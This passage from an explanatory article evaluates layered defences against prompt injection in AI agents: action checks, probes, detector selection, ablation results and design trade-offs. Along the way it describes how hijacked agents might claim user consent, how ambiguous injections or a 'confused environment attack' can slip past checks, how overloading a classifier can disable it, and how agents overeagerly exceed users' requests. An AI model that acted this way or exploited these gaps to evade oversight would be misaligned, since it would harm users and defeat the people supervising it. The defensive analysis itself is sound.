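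The action check never receives the wording that got past the probe and misled the agent, so that wording can't affect the check directly. Removing the agent's explanations from the check's input also stops a hijacked agent from claiming that the user has already approved the action.

The drawback is that the check can't tell where values came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search result or made it up. When Anthropic also showed the check the agent's messages and the tool results, it got worse at catching unauthorised actions. The check missed the fewest unauthorised actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

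When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the second agent's action check would treat the first agent's instruction as a message from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. When the second agent finishes, the check reviews that agent's whole action history and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

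The layers still share at least one weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. An injected instruction that closely resembles the user's request could exploit the same ambiguity in both the agent and the check. Both are also Claude models, and related models may make the same mistakes.

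#### Two stages in the action check

The action check combines two stages. The first quickly answers yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model runs a second stage, in which it reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both together.

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
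|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The software blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so this combination reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged. It also cleared about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged data thefts.

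The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which the agent, without any attacker, went further than the user wanted, and either an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The 17% miss rate therefore does not estimate how many prompt injections get through. It is also imprecise, because nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The synthetic examples of data theft resemble what an injected agent might attempt, but Anthropic generated them directly rather than by hijacking an agent.

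#### How false alarms accumulate

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent on a long task may need approval for hundreds of actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 checked actions is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

With the first stage alone, the same session would contain 17 wrong blocks on average.

Auto mode can tolerate false alarms because a block does not end the session. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it as a tool result, and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would reach 20 false alarms only after about 5,000 checked actions. Three in a row should be extremely rare if errors are independent, but an agent that retries a slightly different version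 of the same harmless command may well trigger the same error again.

Accumulation also makes some usage statistics hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode "is doing real work". At a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 checked actions.

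### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares models with and without the surrounding layers. Attackers made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, and 10 attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. Each table cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them, for models using extended reasoning.

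| Model | Coding, with probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |

The probes removed about 70% of successful coding attacks on three of the models but only about 10% of those on Mythos 5. The number of coding scenarios with at least one successful attack on Mythos 5 rose from eight to 11 of 40, probably by chance. The benefit may have been small because the few attacks that worked on Mythos 5 were also the ones the probes missed. In computer use, the probes removed between 28% and 54% of successful attacks, and the number of scenarios with at least one success barely changed for any model.

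Auto mode did far better in the browser, where it reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 406 of 1,290 attempts to one. It helped the most vulnerable models most and nearly eliminated the differences between models. Developers who can't switch to a more robust model may therefore still get good protection from the layers around their current one.

Anthropic attributes the result to the design, in which the probes and the action check "fail independently" because they act on incoming data and outgoing actions. This separation makes independence more plausible but does not establish it. The card gives no browser results for either layer alone, so readers can't compare the joint miss rate with the product of the separate rates. If the probes had removed 70% of the browser attacks on Opus 4.8, as they did in coding, the action check would have had to miss fewer than 1% of the rest to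 reach 0.08%. In March it missed 5.7% of the synthetic data thefts, so either the check would have had to improve a great deal by July, or the browser attacks would have had to be easier for these layers to stop. The card also leaves open whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode itself.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of such scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the card's percentages and that the zero holds only with auto mode, but its headline is stronger than 129 scenarios can support.

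Other press figures need more care. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, gives the same 31.5% without safeguards but 0.5% with them. The July card gives 0.08% with safeguards. Without extended reasoning, the May figure is lower, at zero compared with 0.08% in July. The two cards probably describe different configurations, because the July figures are for auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. The differences also amount to only a handful of attempts.

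An earlier result suggests that safeguards may not stop persistent attackers. According to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of at least one successful attack within 200 attempts in computer use was 78.6% without safeguards (11 of 14 scenarios) and 57.1% with them (eight of 14). Attackers could therefore still succeed in most of the vulnerable scenarios despite the safeguards of that time.

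### Comparing auto mode with people

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested whether it was at least as safe as a typical user asked to approve each action. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

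The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because their mistakes could not harm their own projects. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts, while they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently push back when they are asked less often and about something more substantial.

According to the published counts, auto mode missed 116 of 1,053 commands, or 11.0%. If the testers had been as likely to refuse these as any others, they would have caught about 16, but they caught six. Together, a tester and auto mode would have missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, so their misses do not appear to be independent. Commands that look harmless to a model apparently tend to look harmless to people too, and adding a person to review every prompt would have gained almost nothing. A person who sees only the few cases that a check refers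 to them might be more attentive, but this study did not test that.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

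#### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or a data leak. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 with auto mode.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the attempts are independent. If all 720 are, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/720, or about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. However, repeated attempts at one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial instead, the upper limit is 3/72, or about 4%. Both limits apply only to scenarios like those in the test.

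The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode contributed, because without any safeguards the same attacks succeeded against the Claude models in only 0.09% of attempts on average (two of 2,160). The attackers had optimised the injections against Opus 4.7, which is older than the Claude models tested. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about layers. With full access and no check, 19.03% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI's own automatic reviewer reduced that to 5.83%, a drop of more than two thirds, although OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

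Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell developers to run a malicious second program before testing. This realistic attack is hard for every layer at once, because the instructions and the command look normal and the user did ask for the tests.

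Later that month, an outside researcher reported a way to bypass auto mode that the test set did not cover. Willison (2026) first discussed it as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that the term does not quite fit, because the model never follows an attacker's instructions. He calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment leads to the harm. A test of injections would not include such a case, though the result is just as bad for a user whose machine runs the attacker's code.

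### What happens when a layer is removed

Running the same attacks without a layer is the most direct way to find out what that layer contributes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets. An automated attacker sent the chatbot ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, keeping the most successful messages and rewriting them for the next round. These were direct injections, so the results may not apply to instructions planted in emails.

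The researchers tested five defences that try to recognise or resist the attack:

- security rules in the system prompt,
- the same rules repeated at both ends of the prompt,
- markers around the user's text,
- a stated priority for the developer's instructions, and
- a screen that checks incoming messages with patterns and a language model.

They also tested an output filter, which is ordinary software that blocks a reply if it contains text from the system prompt.

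Each of the first five layers failed when used alone. The incoming screen lasted 39 rounds, and the repeated rules lasted longest, at 277. In every case the attacker made little progress for a long time, then suddenly obtained nearly everything. In a test of 25 rounds, most of the five looked fairly strong, although all had begun to leak.

With all six defences in place, none of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 did. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30, so none contained a complete secret in recognisable form. Five defences that had each failed within 2,770 attacks together protected the secrets through 5,000. This is encouraging for layering, but it comes from one campaign against one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

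The filter's perfect record is weak evidence, because the filter and the researchers' scoring both search for exact text. A leak that got past the filter would usually have gone uncounted too. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that an encoded or reworded secret would escape both. The filter also had no recorded leaks when used alone, so the experiment can't show whether the other layers add anything to it. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of such defences.

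The same problem can arise when evaluating any layered system. If the judge that counts successful attacks resembles one of the layers, it will tend to miss the same attacks as that layer and leave them out of the results.

### Choosing detectors for each input

A developer with several injection classifiers can choose which ones to run on each email. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to select detectors according to the input. This approach depends on detectors having different strengths. In the paper's tests, a small fine-tuned classifier caught all the attacks in a tool-related category but missed 36.3% of those in a category of hidden, deceptive injections. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, missed 21.4% of the tool-related attacks and 13.7% of the hidden ones.

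SCOUT works in four steps.

1. The software keeps 400 reference texts and a record of how each detector performed on them. For a new input, it retrieves the ten that most resemble it in structure, ignoring the topic.
2. A small language model reads these records and predicts, for each detector, whether its verdict on the new input will be correct and how long it will take.
3. The software runs the cheap detectors that it expects to be right, in parallel, and combines their verdicts. If *y* is 1 for "attack" and 0 for "harmless", and *w* is the trust in a detector, the weighted vote is *v* = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*.
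4. If the larger of *v* and 1 − *v* falls below a threshold, the detectors disagree too much, and the software asks the judge, provided that it expects the judge to be right. Otherwise the vote decides.

The researchers tested the method on 255 attacks and 195 harmless texts. The table compares it with simpler ways of combining the same detectors.

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Total time |
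|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the cheap detectors | 25.1% | 28.2% | 26 s |
| GPT-4o on every text | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| Vote of all cheap detectors, GPT-4o if they disagree | 9.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

Majority voting did badly because several weak detectors can outvote the one that catches the attack. Combining GPT-4o with cheaper detectors in a fixed sequence accounted for about half of the reduction in missed attacks, and choosing detectors for each input accounted for the rest. SCOUT flagged more than three times as many harmless texts as GPT-4o did, so it might be the worse choice for an agent whose mail is almost all harmless.

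Adding two detectors to the pool without changing anything else raised the miss rate from 6.3% to 10.2%, while false positives fell from 7.2% to 5.1%. A new detector that votes "harmless" can cancel a correct alarm. On a separate benchmark about conflicting instructions, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks and GPT-4o alone missed 0.8%, but GPT-4o flagged more than twice as many harmless texts.

Zhang and colleagues also passed the attacks that SCOUT missed to an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The agent carried out all 16 of them, and 252 of 255 attacks when there was no detector, so the model stopped almost nothing as an additional layer. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the detector selection. Such attackers could try to make an injection resemble reference texts on which a weak detector had done well, so that the software relies on that detector.

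### Design choices

#### Order and cost

Layers that use little compute usually come first, so that heavier ones process only what remains. If the first layer uses *c*₁ units of compute per item and sends a share *q* of items to a second layer that uses *c*₂, the average per item is *c*₁ + *qc*₂. Auto mode's first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions. If that stage uses 1 unit per action and the second uses, say, 20, the average for harmless actions is 2.7 units, compared with 20 for running the second stage on all of them.

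The order of the layers affects safety when an early layer can approve an item without further checks, because later layers cannot catch what it misses. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project folder without the action check. It also applies users' own lists of permitted commands, but it suspends rules that in effect allow any command, since otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the check. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were that broad.

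A fixed control works best as the last layer, next to the mailbox or the network, where every action has to pass through it regardless of the earlier layers' results.

#### Block or warn

In auto mode, the probe issues warnings and the action check blocks actions. These roles suit their positions because a false warning does little harm, while an action approved by mistake may be impossible to undo.

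But a layer that only warns still depends on the model to heed the warning. If a probe flags an email and the agent follows the email's instructions anyway, a single weakness in the model has defeated both layers. A developer can rule out the most serious actions instead of leaving them to judgement. Auto mode's "hard denies", for example, include sending secrets to an outside destination. The check is never supposed to approve these actions, even if the user asks, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

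#### When a layer stops working

A classifier can also fail by timing out or going offline. The system must then either continue without it or stop. Continuing keeps the assistant useful, but an attacker who can overload the classifier, perhaps with an extremely long email, can disable it. Stopping is safer, but makes the assistant unavailable whenever any layer is. Three layers that are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, at different moments, would interrupt the service for about two hours a month.

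When a layer is offline, a reasonable compromise is to block only the riskier actions. For example, if the probe is offline, the email assistant can still summarise mail but cannot send attachments until the probe is back. Layers that run on the same service may go offline together, so at least one of them, preferably a fixed control, should run elsewhere.

A working layer can also block a repair. Willison reports an outside researcher's observation that, in a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. An action check that evaluates each action separately may not detect that a destructive command is undoing damage. Developers therefore need a way to halt the agent and everything it has started without relying on the agent's cooperation or the check's approval.

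#### Separate updates, joint tests

Each layer needs its own update schedule because some take much longer to update than others. But each release changes which attacks reach the other layers, so testing only the updated layer is not enough.

In work on auto mode, for example, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the action check more context, such as whether a destination for code is public or private. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

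The update was clearly worthwhile, and it worked by giving the action check information it had lacked. But the 2% of attacks that the check newly misses could matter disproportionately. The loss is harmless if the probe and the model stop those attacks, but if the action check was the only layer stopping them, they will now succeed despite the lower average.

To find such a hole, developers should record what each layer would have decided about every attack in the test set, even if another layer has already blocked the attack. For the action check, this means letting the agent continue in a simulated environment and judging what it tries to do. With three layers, each attack then falls into one of eight groups, from "caught by all" to "missed by all". After updating a layer, developers should first examine the attacks that only that layer had caught.
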